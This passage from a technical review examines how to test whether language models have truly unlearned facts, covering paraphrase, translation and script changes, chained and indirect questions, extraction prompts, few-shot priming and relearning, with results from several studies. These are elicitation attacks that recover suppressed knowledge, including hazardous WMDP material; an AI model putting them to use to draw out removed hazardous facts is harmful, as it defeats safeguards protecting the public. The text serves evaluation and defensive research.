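The forget set has 400 questions, so the model unlearned with SAUL went from about one leak to about six, and the one unlearned with Sharp Min–Max went from one or two to about fourteen. These are large relative increases, but a developer could reasonably conclude from the table that rewording is a minor problem.

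*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test and got a very different result. It counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. The forget set has 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Iceland and Britain, which the model had learned about in pretraining. Three small open models each wrote five paraphrases of every question, 15 in all. The unlearned model was given each paraphrase once alone and once after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourage a model to answer rather than refuse, for a total of about thirty attempts per fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was correct.

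Unlearned models revealed up to 43 percentage points more of the facts this way than when each question was asked once. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the same approach with nine paraphrases produced an increase of 6 to 28 points. The score also includes the attempts with worked examples, so these increases are not due to paraphrasing alone.

They are also not entirely due to hidden knowledge. The original model's score rose by 31 points as well, to 76 percent, simply because it had more chances. More attempts also help a model that is guessing. If it guesses right with probability g each time, and the guesses are independent, its chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is

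1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

With g = 0.02 and n = 15, the formula gives 26 percent. With a yes-or-no question, where g = 0.5, it gives more than 99.99 percent. TOFU contains many such questions ("Has Takashi Nakamura received international recognition for his works?"), which is one reason Singh and colleagues wrote their own, with dates, names and places as answers. Real models tend to repeat the same guess, so the true figures will be lower. Testing a retain-only model with the same number of attempts would show how much lower, but there usually isn't such a model for knowledge from pretraining.

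The formula also applies to bad paraphrases. If 2 percent of paraphrases reveal the answer, about 26 percent of questions will have at least one that does among their 15. Scoring by the worst case therefore requires a much lower rate of bad paraphrases than scoring by the average.

Singh and colleagues also provide direct evidence that even a strict paraphrase test can miss knowledge a model still holds. They took models that had passed or nearly passed the test and trained them briefly on the retain set, which covers related events such as Apollo 11 and the eruption at Pompeii but doesn't contain the forgotten facts. The table shows the percentage of forgotten facts the models revealed in the worst case before and after this relearning.

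| Unlearning method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 23 |
| JensUn, trained twice as long | 1 | 3 |

GradDiff suppressed the forgotten facts almost perfectly across about thirty attempts per fact, yet training on other facts restored most of what the original model could answer, so the forgotten facts must have remained in the weights in some form. KL-Div and JensUn, Singh and colleagues' own method, both train the model to give a fixed reply to forget-set questions, with "No idea" as the default for JensUn. All the methods in the table trained on five paraphrases of each question. The test paraphrases came from different models, but a model that has learned to avoid a topic in many wordings may well avoid it in a few more. Paraphrase tests are therefore weakest against methods that train on paraphrases.

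### A test in 174 languages

Singh and colleagues tested only in English and say that a change of language might expose failures their test misses. Skow and colleagues built a benchmark for this, the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor. A tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions, and this one varies the languages in which the model learned a fact, unlearned it, is asked about it and answers, as well as the wording.

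It covers 174 language-script pairs, so a language written in two scripts counts twice. Little training text is available for 101 of them. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on translated facts. Training each one separately on 27 languages gave 81 models, and they trained 22 more on mixtures of languages. Each of these 103 original models has its own retain-only model. Skow and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each of the 81 single-language models: GradDiff, SimNPO (a simplified form of negative preference optimization) and RMU (a form of representation steering). This gave 243 unlearned models, and another 44 made from the mixtures brought the total to 287.

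Comparing methods fairly is difficult because each can run for a longer or shorter time. A method that runs too long may produce gibberish in every language and appear thorough. One that stops too early may appear to do little damage because it has hardly removed anything. Skow and colleagues saved each model at short intervals and measured its progress in the language of unlearning:

progress = (pFT − pt) / (pFT − pO)

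Here pFT and pO are the same as in the formula for residual access, and pt is the unlearned model's probability at time t. They kept the first version that had lost at least 95 percent of the original model's advantage. If unlearning used several languages, the average loss had to be at least 95 percent, and the loss in each language at least 90 percent. All the methods then start from about the same amount of forgetting in the language used for unlearning, so differences in other languages show how far the forgetting spreads.

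Translations need the same checks as paraphrases. Skow and colleagues compared nine language models with NLLB, a dedicated translation system, and chose GPT-5.2-chat. A blinded judge model preferred its translations 95 percent of the time. They instructed GPT-5.2-chat not to change the relation between the answer and the fact. They also translated samples back into English to compare them with the originals. This tests two translations at once, so a bad score may come from errors in the translation back into English. In 19 languages, more than half of the question-answer pairs failed the back-translation step.

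Poor translations are unlikely to have produced many false leaks, though. If a translated question makes no sense, the original model can't answer it either, and Skow and colleagues excluded such cases when they looked for the language with the most remaining access. But this leaves those languages untested.

### Why question and answer change separately

Suppose a model learned a fact in Spanish. If a tester asks about it in German and scores the Spanish answer, the result shows whether the model can retrieve the fact from a German question. If the tester scores a German answer instead, the model must also express the fact in German, so a failure could come from either retrieving the fact or expressing it. Skow and colleagues therefore varied the question and answer languages separately. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer, before any unlearning.

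| Model | Nothing translated | Question translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Translating only the question left more than half of the gain, while translating the answer as well left very little, especially in Llama. Some of the further drop may come from the scoring. During fine-tuning, the model learned one specific answer sentence in Spanish. The score then measures the probability of one specific German translation, so a model that would state the fact in slightly different German scores low. A tester who wants to find leaks should translate the question and leave the answer in the language the model learned it in.

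After unlearning, the methods looked almost equally good in the language used for unlearning but very different in other languages. The first three rows show the percentage of the original model's advantage that unlearning removed.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, nothing translated | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
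| Removed, both translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

RMU scores best in the language of unlearning and worst when both question and answer are in another language, so a tester who checked only one language would rank the methods wrongly. GradDiff's 110.5 percent is an average in which negative values of residual access cancel out leaks, but GradDiff was still the most thorough of the three methods. In 12 of the 70 models in this analysis, access to the removed knowledge did not exceed the retain-only level in any other language.

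Chance may inflate the figures for the worst language, because each is a maximum over dozens of languages, some of which only just met the minimum advantage of 0.05. But chance doesn't explain the figures entirely. For RMU, Russian was the worst language in 27 of the 70 models and English in 10. For SimNPO, no language was worst in more than five. A tester can't rely on any single language, though it would be sensible to include Russian when testing RMU.

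Unlearning in more languages reduces disclosure but produces more gibberish. Skow and colleagues tested models that had learned the facts in six languages, and used a judge model to classify the generated answers. After unlearning in English alone, 55 percent of the answers to forget-set questions disclosed the fact fully. After unlearning in all six languages, 14 percent did, but the share of gibberish rose from 3 to 17 percent. They also developed COVER, a method for choosing a few languages from which forgetting should spread best. With three languages chosen this way, the average access left in the others was 8 to 27 percent lower than with an average choice. Much of the knowledge is still accessible, so a tester should look in the languages that the developer did not use.

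Translation can also weaken a safeguard that does not change the model's weights. The guardrail classifier in ICCU withstood paraphrasing but degraded under translation. If such a filter is the only protection, every question it misses reaches a model that still has all of its knowledge.

### Changing the script or the phrasing

Skow and colleagues' most striking example stays within Hindi, which people normally write in the Devanagari script but also write in Latin letters. The researchers made a model unlearn facts using questions in Latin letters, with the answers in Devanagari throughout. One question was which genre Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, mainly writes in.

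| Script of the question | Probability of the correct answer before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 |

Both versions of the question have the same words in the same order and the same expected answer. The fact seems to be gone when the question is in Latin script, but in Devanagari the model gives the answer almost as high a probability as before. A retain-only model could sometimes guess the genre, but not with 95 percent probability, so this is about as clear a case of suppression as a test of outputs can give.

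In 16 runs with two model families and two unlearning methods, forgetting was much stronger when the test used the same script as the unlearning, and this held in both directions. Skow and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular forms of a question rather than its meaning. Writing a question in another script is a particularly good transformation for testing because it is unlikely to change the meaning and needs no translator.

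They also compared types of English paraphrase. GPT-5.4 rewrote TOFU's 4,000 questions using 25 types, including changes of word order, voice and punctuation, and a control that leaves the question unchanged. Not every type suits every question, so this produced 52,916 paraphrases, about 13 per question. After unlearning with SimNPO, the researchers compared the types in pairs on questions that both types covered, and recorded which type led the model to give the correct answer a higher probability.

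Paraphrases that change modal verbs, such as "can" and "might", ranked first in all three model families after unlearning, winning 68 percent of these comparisons. They had won 78 percent before unlearning, so they were already the easiest wording for the original models, and unlearning reduced their lead. Their rank therefore doesn't show that unlearning is particularly weak against modal verbs, and only 28 questions in this comparison had a modal-verb version. Five other types of paraphrase gained 4 to 7 points. Among them, paraphrases that rearrange main and subordinate clauses rose from 55 to 59 percent, and those that change the form of the sentence, for example from a question to a command, rose from 54 to 58 percent.

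These differences are too small to justify building a suite around one type. The ranking before unlearning is still useful, because the wordings that the original model answers best leave the most room for a leak to show. A tester can work out that ranking without using the unlearned model. Differences between individual wordings can be large. For a question about an author born in Baku, the unlearned model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.83 when the question started with "Tell me" and 0.62 when it started with "What is".

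### A study that found little leakage in translation

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, also asked unlearned models translated questions and found hardly any leaks. They used four unlearning methods to remove knowledge of two TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B, then translated the 40 questions about them into seven languages. All but one of the 280 translations passed a back-translation check. Of the 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95 percent) leaked. The same models leaked far more when given adversarial English prompts, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that those prompts, rather than plain translation, expose the main weakness.

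The choice of model doesn't explain the difference from Skow and colleagues' results, since both studies used Llama-3.2-3B. But Skow and colleagues' averages also include Tiny Aya and Qwen3, which transfer more knowledge between languages. In Llama, fine-tuning raised the probability of a correct answer by only 0.03 on average when both question and answer were in another language. That figure is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that Llama had little knowledge to leak in other languages in the first place.

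The two studies also measured different things. Residual access is a share of the original model's advantage over the retain-only model, and that advantage may be small. If the original model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.11 in some language, and the retain-only model gave it 0.05, a residual access of 50 percent means that the unlearned model gives it 0.08. At that probability, the fact would rarely appear in a generated answer. A model could therefore keep half of its access in its worst language and still pass nearly all of Gupta and colleagues' questions.

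That isn't the whole explanation, because Skow and colleagues also found many leaks in generated text, including the 55 percent after unlearning in English alone. But the models in that experiment had learned the facts directly in all six languages, so they could answer in each before unlearning. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their model on TOFU's English questions, so any knowledge in Arabic or Hindi had to carry over from English.

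Their scoring may also have missed leaks. They counted an answer to a translated question as a leak if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3, whereas they used a judge model for the adversarial prompts. Word overlap is a poor measure across languages. If the reference is in English and the model answers in Hindi, a correct answer shares almost no words with it. If the reference is a translation, a correct answer can still differ in word order or choice of words. The results partly fit this concern. The three languages that use the Latin alphabet had the most leaks, with 16 in German, 8 in Spanish and 5 in French. Chinese had 4, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none.

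The leak rates are also suspiciously uniform. In German, each of the four methods leaked on exactly 4 of the 40 questions, although they work quite differently. Perhaps the same few questions pass the threshold regardless of what the model has forgotten, because the facts are easy to guess or because the answer repeats words from the question. For example, one of the two authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City, which a retain-only model might well guess from his name.

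The small forget set makes the results less precise. With 40 questions, finding no leaks in a language is still compatible with a true leak rate as high as about 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The four methods were also tested on the same questions, so the 1,116 answers contain less information than 1,116 independent answers would. But a leak rate of, say, 50 percent would still show up in a sample this small. The effect of removing two authors might also spread across languages differently from the effect of removing the 20 in TOFU's largest forget set, which Skow and colleagues used. Neither study varied the size of the forget set in its translation tests, so this remains open.

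Most of the gap probably depends on whether the original model could answer in those languages at all. Gupta and colleagues report no leak rate for the original model on the translated questions. A leak rate of 10 percent on the German questions after unlearning would mean that nothing was removed if the original model also answered 10 percent, but that most of the access was gone if it had answered 60 percent. In Skow and colleagues' results, Spanish, French and German were among the ten languages in which Llama gained most when both question and answer were in the new language, with increases of 0.17 to 0.18. Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese were not in the top ten. Gupta and colleagues found 29 of their 33 leaks in Spanish, French and German, which is consistent with models leaking mainly in languages they could already answer in.

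The 2.95 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of removal, though it suggests that someone who simply asks in another language won't often get the fact from a model like this one. Putting the same 280 questions to the original and retain-only models would show how much knowledge there was to remove. Asking for the answers in English would make the test more sensitive, since Llama's average gain was 0.45 when only the question was in another language.

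## Asking for the fact indirectly

A reworded or translated question still asks for the fact outright, but people also ask for facts indirectly, for example by describing someone whose name they can't recall. An unlearned model that avoids the familiar question may still answer an indirect one. That result is harder to interpret because the model needs other facts to answer, and it may be able to work out the removed fact from them.

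Suppose the forget set contains the invented fact that the composer Ilva Renn was born in Tartu, Estonia, and the retain set includes the fact that Renn wrote an opera called *The Salt Ferry*.

| Transformation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (source question) | Where was Ilva Renn born? | Tartu |
| Description instead of the name | Where was the composer of *The Salt Ferry* born? | Tartu |
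| Chain of facts | Which river runs through the city where Ilva Renn was born? | The Emajõgi |
| Partial cue | Complete the sentence: "Born in ____, Ilva Renn later wrote *The Salt Ferry*." | Tartu |
| Question that depends on the fact | Can Ilva Renn enter a competition for composers born in the Baltic states? | Yes |

A model that fails the river question may have lost the birthplace, or it may never have learned which river runs through the city. The tester should therefore ask about the connecting fact separately ("Which river runs through Tartu?") and ask the original model the whole question. Questions with more steps are also harder. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently, answers only about 73 percent of three-step questions correctly.

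The competition question has the opposite weakness, since a model can guess "yes". A tester can pair it with the same question about composers born in Finland. A model that uses the fact should answer yes to the first and no to the second, so the metamorphic relation requires the answers to differ. Random guesses differ half the time and are both right a quarter of the time, so one pair is weak evidence. For a similar reason, the cue in the table contains no part of the answer, because even the letter T would help a model that had never learned the fact.

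### Multi-step questions

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate chained questions from the original model's knowledge. They start with a person, such as Stephen King, ask the model a range of questions about them, and convert the answers into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). They then ask about the people and things named in those answers, and so on, following fewer new names in each round to keep the graph of triples small. They also use the model to rate how relevant each triple is to the person, and to check whether two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", refer to the same entity.

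For the famous people in the RWKU benchmark, the graphs had about 58 entries after one round and 141 after three. Building each graph took between 228 and 1,942 model calls, but a tester can reuse it for every unlearning method. Because the facts come from the original model, few questions test things that model never knew. The method works less well for specialist knowledge, such as the subjects in WMDP, where models struggle to answer consistently even before unlearning.

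Each question is built from a path through the graph. Answering "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one fact, and answering "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two. A question about who is married to that book's author takes three. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions for each path length and tested 12 unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with four of the methods listed separately.

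| Model | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Negative preference optimization | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

ULD trains an assistant model on the forget set and uses its predictions to push the main model away from the same answers. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the change from the original weights. With all 12 methods, the unlearned model answered more questions correctly as the questions chained more facts together, although the original model answered fewer. On average, unlearned models kept 20 percent of the original model's accuracy on one-fact questions and 40 percent on three-fact questions. Two other models showed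 the same trend, as did TOFU, where the averages were 20.6, 26.8 and 33.7 percent for one-, two- and three-fact questions.

Aliases had a smaller effect. Replacing a name in the middle of a two-fact question with an alias raised the average from 27.0 to 29.4 percent. The increase appeared for all 12 methods, but they were tested on the same questions, so these results aren't independent. Prompting the model to solve the question step by step made almost no difference.

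The RWKU results rest on only about six people, because Shah and colleagues unlearned 1 percent of the benchmark's 200 people at a time and averaged three runs. They also report no scores for a retain-only model, so some correct answers may be guesses or inferences.

Questions of different lengths may also test different facts. In the King example, the one-fact and two-fact questions have the answer Stephen King, but the three-fact question has the answer Tabitha King. Unlearning damaged facts two steps from the forgotten ones less than facts one step away (67.7 percent retained versus 61.7), so longer chains might score higher partly because they reach facts that unlearning affected less. A cleaner comparison would keep the same target fact and change only the route to it, as in the Ilva Renn examples.

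Multi-step questions also don't replace other tests. For 11 of the 12 methods, RWKU's own questions, which include adversarial ones, drew out more of the removed knowledge than the multi-step suite did on average. After gradient ascent, for instance, the model scored 39.6 percent on RWKU's questions and 24.8 percent on the suite. The two tests ranked the methods similarly (rank correlation 0.87).

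### Why chained questions might take another route

A language model processes text through a series of layers, 32 in this Llama model. Shah and colleagues used PatchScopes to find the layer at which the model settles on a name. PatchScopes takes the activations from one layer and inserts them into a prompt built from repetitions such as "cat is cat", so that the model's continuation puts those activations into words.

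When the model was asked who wrote *The Shining*, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. When it was asked who wrote the book with Jack Torrance, the book's title appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author's name in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model could hardly resolve the direct question but still resolved both steps of the indirect one. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning disrupts the middle layers, where the model resolves direct questions, but leaves intact the route through later layers that it uses for indirect ones.

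This is a hypothesis based on one running example, which they chose because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the indirect one. They did no quantitative analysis. Layers 12 to 32 also include the middle of the network, so the two routes aren't clearly separate. A simpler explanation fits the results too: unlearning mainly changes replies to text that resembles its training examples, and a question about Jack Torrance resembles them less.

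### Five question forms on TOFU

In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared direct and indirect questions while testing an unlearning method of the same name. The method weakens internal activations associated with the forget set and lowers the probability of the answers in that set. They tested it with the 400 TOFU questions about 20 removed authors, in five forms. One question gives an author's birthplace, birth date and genre and asks for the author's full name, which is Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

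| Form | Version of this question |
|---|---|
| Original | TOFU's own wording |
| Paraphrase | The same request in different words |
| Indirect | "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa." |
| Clue | The original with its last quarter replaced by a blank, and a request to complete the fact |
| Extraction | The original, with a request to reproduce the memorized answer exactly |

The original and paraphrase forms each had one prompt per question, and the other forms each had three, with somewhat different instructions. That makes 11 prompts per question and 4,400 answers per model.

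The indirect and clue forms have design problems. The indirect prompt takes the author's name from the answer, so in this example it reveals the name the original question asks for. When the question is about the father's profession, a model that knows the profession could describe the author at length without mentioning it. The clue prompt hides the end of the question instead of the answer. Here, a model would naturally complete it with the author's genre, which the scoring would not count as a leak.

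The next table shows the percentage of responses that contained the expected answer or a known alias. The last column shows Yu and colleagues' five-form averages with the extraction results removed.

| Model | Extraction | Average of the other four forms |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.75 | 7.15 |
| Retain-only model | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 9.42 | 4.37 |
| RMU | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| PDU | 1.00 | 0.19 |
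| Cascade | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For every model that leaked at all, extraction prompts drew out the most answers. But even the original model, which was trained on all 400 answers, produced the expected answer less than a fifth of the time. TOFU's answers are usually full sentences, so a correct reply in slightly different words doesn't contain the expected answer. Since the test detects so few answers even in the original model, the low rates for unlearned models are weak evidence of removal.

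Yu and colleagues also measured how many of the reference answer's words appeared in each reply. Averaged over the five forms, this overlap was 0.445 for the original model, 0.304 for the retain-only model, which never saw the facts, and 0.043 for Cascade. The printed examples suggest that Cascade scores so low because it tends to answer "I'm not sure I can help with that", while a model that makes up a plausible profession for the author's father repeats much of the reference sentence. Low overlap therefore shows that the model avoids answering, but not whether it still has the fact.

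Other results in the same paper show that overlap can be misleading. When Yu and colleagues applied Cascade to a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the overlap of its written answers to the original questions fell to 0.01, but the model still gave the correct answers a probability of 0.51. The original model gave them 0.98 and the retain-only model 0.09, so residual access is (0.51 − 0.09) / (0.98 − 0.09) = 0.47, or nearly half of the original model's advantage over the retain-only model. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Cascade left only about 5 percent of that advantage.

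Individual answers also varied with the form of the prompt. The Cascade model refused when asked directly for the name of an author born in Seoul, but gave the correct name, Tae-ho Park, when the prompt described the request as a memorization test. The original model answered the direct question incorrectly but also gave the correct name in reply to this extraction prompt. For another author, Rajeev Majumdar, the original model answered the direct question correctly but named Agatha Christie in reply to the extraction prompt. No single form of prompt is reliably the best way to elicit a fact, even from a model that still has it.

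### When the model can infer the answer

Suppose the retain set also mentions that Ilva Renn's birthplace is now a museum, and that the museum stands on a square in Tartu. An unlearned model that answers "Tartu" may have worked it out from these two facts. Researchers disagree on whether that counts as failed removal.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* counts it as a failure. Its definition requires that even a strong adversary be unable to infer the fact from what the model still knows:

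f(G, e) ≤ γ

Here e is the target fact, G is the set of facts the unlearned model still holds, f is a judge's score for how strongly G supports e, and γ is the highest acceptable score. For example, a model may answer no when asked whether Mount Fuji is a volcano but still hold the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

To apply the definition, the researchers chose 200 real facts that each of two models knew. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts up to three steps away, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and kept the facts it confirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model, o4-mini, then used only those facts to rate from 0 to 5 how well they supported the target fact. On a sample of 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The final score is the average relative fall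 in the rating, where 1 means the target fact can no longer be inferred and 0 means unlearning had no effect.

In most of the 40 settings, this score was at least 20 percent lower than the score for the target fact alone. The largest percentage drops, such as from 0.157 to 0.076, mostly came from settings where unlearning had achieved little anyway. Where unlearning was very effective, the drop was often small, but there was more damage to the model's answers about neighboring facts. With one method on a Qwen model, the score fell only from 0.963 to 0.941, but just 61 percent of those answers stayed the same. Negative preference optimization on a Llama model was a better compromise. The score fell from 0.690 to 0.585, and 94 percent of the answers about neighboring facts were unchanged.

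In the paper's main example, the model was no longer confident after unlearning that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still held that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target from these facts. That is a reasonable guess, but architects don't necessarily design every building a client owns. Because the judge made the connection, the score reflects what a capable person could infer from the model's answers, whereas Shah and colleagues' questions require the unlearned model to connect the facts itself.

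Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reason for a standard this strict in *The Erasure Illusion*. They distinguish data-level unlearning, where the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain texts, from knowledge-level unlearning, which removes everything the model could have learned or derived from those texts. They associate the first with privacy and the second with copyright and safety.

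In their first experiment, they trained a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then made it unlearn one novel. They reasoned that if the knowledge was gone, a test should also rate that novel's fan fiction as forgotten. Instead, the less a fan-fiction sentence resembled the novel in the model's internal representations, the more likely the test was to rate it as not forgotten.

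They then generated new sentences related to each forget set but distant from it in the model's representations. To check that the sentences were related, they kept only those that became more probable when the model trained on the forget set. They scored the original text and the new sentences with seven measures of forgetting, across three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of 126 comparisons, or 61.1 percent. Of the 42 comparisons for each forget set, 38 differed by this much for the novel, 22 for biological weapons knowledge and 17 for toxic comments. In 9 of the 77, the new sentences scored as more forgotten than the original text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect unlearning could explain the gap, but argue that a good measure should report the worst case across related text.

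The opposing view, which the relation in this reference follows, is that only knowledge beyond the retain-only model's counts as a leak. The distinction matters in the fan-fiction experiment because the model had trained on the fan fiction, but the request covered only the novel. A retain-only model would have trained on the same fan fiction, so the text should be familiar to it. By this standard, a model that had forgotten the fan fiction would have lost knowledge it was supposed to keep.

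Shah and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the Books part of MUSE, where the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on MUSE's measures of memorization but answered 26.4 percent of three-fact questions. It could have learned some of those answers from the wiki, and Shah and colleagues say their framework is poorly suited to forget and retain sets that overlap in this way.

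Blocking inference also conflicts with preserving the knowledge a model is meant to keep. Shah and colleagues count it as damage if the model forgets that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining*, yet their two-fact question depends on that link. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* treats the loss of such supporting facts as progress, so a developer can't fully satisfy both standards.

The right standard depends on what the developer promised. Suppose the unlearned model names Tartu in 60 percent of its answers and the retain-only model does so in 58 percent, because both can infer it from the facts about the museum. If the developer promised a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on Renn's biography, the result is fine. If the developer promised that nobody could learn Renn's birthplace from the model, neither model meets the standard, and the developer would have to remove the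 museum facts as well or block the answers. If the retain-only model named Tartu only 10 percent of the time, the unlearned model would fail under either promise. For hazardous knowledge, the stricter promise is usually the relevant one, because a user can do as much harm with instructions the model derived as with instructions it remembered.

### Tracing direct and indirect influence

Mazhar and Galhotra draw a similar distinction for models that predict from tables of data. When a removal request concerns a training record, the model should behave as if it had never seen that record. When it concerns a feature, such as an applicant's location, they require that changing the feature not change the prediction, even indirectly through other features.

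In one of their examples, a lender uses a model to predict whether a borrower will default. The lender removes precise location from the model but keeps commute distance, which it calculates from location. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10 plus 0.004 for every kilometer of commute. Changing the location while holding everything else fixed doesn't change the prediction, so the direct influence is zero. But if an applicant moves from 10 to 35 kilometers from work, the predicted risk rises from 0.14 to 0.24. The total influence is 0.10, all of it mediated by commute distance.

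Their test, causal fuzzing, follows the same steps. The tester supplies a graph showing which features depend on the removed one, sets the removed feature to two values, updates the features that depend on it, and compares the two predictions. The metamorphic relation is that the predictions should match if the removed feature has no influence on the model. Holding the dependent features fixed isolates direct influence, and updating only one path shows how much influence passes through that path. The tester does not change features that are only correlated with the removed one, such as income in the lending example.

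In their first experiments, Mazhar and Galhotra used a simplified simulation of unlearning, in which they retrained a model without the feature's column. After they removed smoking from a heart disease model, two standard measures of feature importance showed almost no remaining influence. The causal test showed that smoking still affected predictions through blood pressure and body mass index. *CAFÉ* added three other unlearning methods. On its two benchmark networks, 84 and 93 percent of the removed feature's influence remained after retraining, through dependent features. With real census data, an estimated 94 percent of the influence of sex remained, because another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife.

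Opposite effects can hide this influence, as they did in the drug-use model. In one case that Mazhar and Galhotra constructed, one path raised the prediction by 0.53 and another lowered it by 0.50. The net effect is 0.03, so the model would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.05. But a change in the data that weakened one path could bring the influence back. Averaging over everyone can also hide the influence. In the census data, age had a moderate influence overall but a dominant one among people under 40. When body mass index was removed, its remaining influence was much stronger for older people.

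Mazhar and Galhotra tried the test only on tabular data and chest X-rays. It is hard to transfer to language models because the fact to be removed is in the model's weights, and a tester can't change it by editing the input. A tester could instead train one copy of a model on the invented fact that Ilva Renn was born in Tartu, train another on the invented fact that Renn was born in Pärnu, and apply the same unlearning method to both. If the method worked, the copies' answers to the river question should no longer depend on which city they had learned.

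## Priming with examples and hints

Priming puts other text in front of a question, usually a few worked examples (few-shot priming) or a hint about the subject. Unlike rewording a question or asking it indirectly, it doesn't change the question itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates few-shot priming with a list of English words and their French equivalents, such as "sea" and "la mer", that ends with "cheese" and a blank. A capable model fills in "fromage". The list shows that the blank calls for a French word, but it doesn't contain "fromage", so the model must have learned the word before seeing the prompt.

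An unlearned model might answer after priming but not before for three reasons. The examples may show what form an answer should take, such as a single letter. They may make the model more likely to attempt an answer, because a text that has answered every question so far is likely to answer the next one. Or the added text may supply the knowledge, either by stating the fact or by making it easy to guess. If priming has only the first two effects, the fact must have come from the weights, so the model still held it. If the added text supplied the fact, the answer is not evidence that unlearning failed.

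With the invented composer Ilva Renn, who was born in Tartu, the choice of primer makes a large difference:

| Text placed before "Where was Ilva Renn born?" | What the answer "Tartu" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Three chemistry questions with short answers | The model still held the fact, barring a lucky guess. |
| The birthplaces of three other composers, all in Estonia | The model may have guessed a large Estonian city. |
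| A note that Renn grew up beside the Emajõgi | The model may have worked out the city from the river. |

A single solved example can restore much of a model's lost ability to answer questions. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested models after pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. Each question came with a passage of text, so the test depended more on reading and answering than on stored facts. Without an example, the pruned model scored below the full model by 23.5 points in Swahili and 12.5 points in Arabic. With one solved example in the same language, the gaps shrank to 5.5 points and 1 point. In Bengali, the gap only narrowed from 10 points to 7.5.

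Examples seem much less able to supply a skill that a model never learned. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on text filtered to US elementary school level, then gave it three solved mathematics problems of each type before the test problem. Its scores rose modestly on elementary problems and not at all on more advanced ones. The paper acknowledges that larger models may learn more from examples. A skill is also harder to convey in a prompt than a fact.

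A prompt can supply a fact or a definition. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is but still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes. If a user tells the model that a tiger is a big, striped cat, it can then reason about tigers. This shows that unlearning alone can't stop a model from using knowledge that a user provides. It doesn't show that unlearning failed, because even a retain-only model could do the same.

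### Five solved questions from another subject

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested priming on two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used two unlearning methods, RMU, which is the form of representation steering described earlier, and LLMU, a version of gradient ascent that also keeps the model close to the original on retained text. They used Wikipedia articles to remove general biology knowledge from some models, and removed knowledge of the biology and cybersecurity topics in WMDP from others. They tested general biology with the biology-related subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

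In the priming test, each prompt began with five multiple-choice questions and the letters of their correct answers, followed by the real question. All five came from one MMLU subject that had little to do with the removed knowledge. The paper lists 17 such subjects, including jurisprudence, marketing and econometrics. The researchers also tried 25 ways of changing the question, including translating it into 11 languages and rewriting it as a poem.

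Before unlearning, the models answered 42 to 71 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, accuracy was below 20 percent in all twelve combinations of model, method and benchmark. Doshi and Stickland report the most effective change for each combination, and in nine of the twelve it at least doubled accuracy. They conclude that unlearning taught the models a filter that simple prompts can get around, rather than removing the information.

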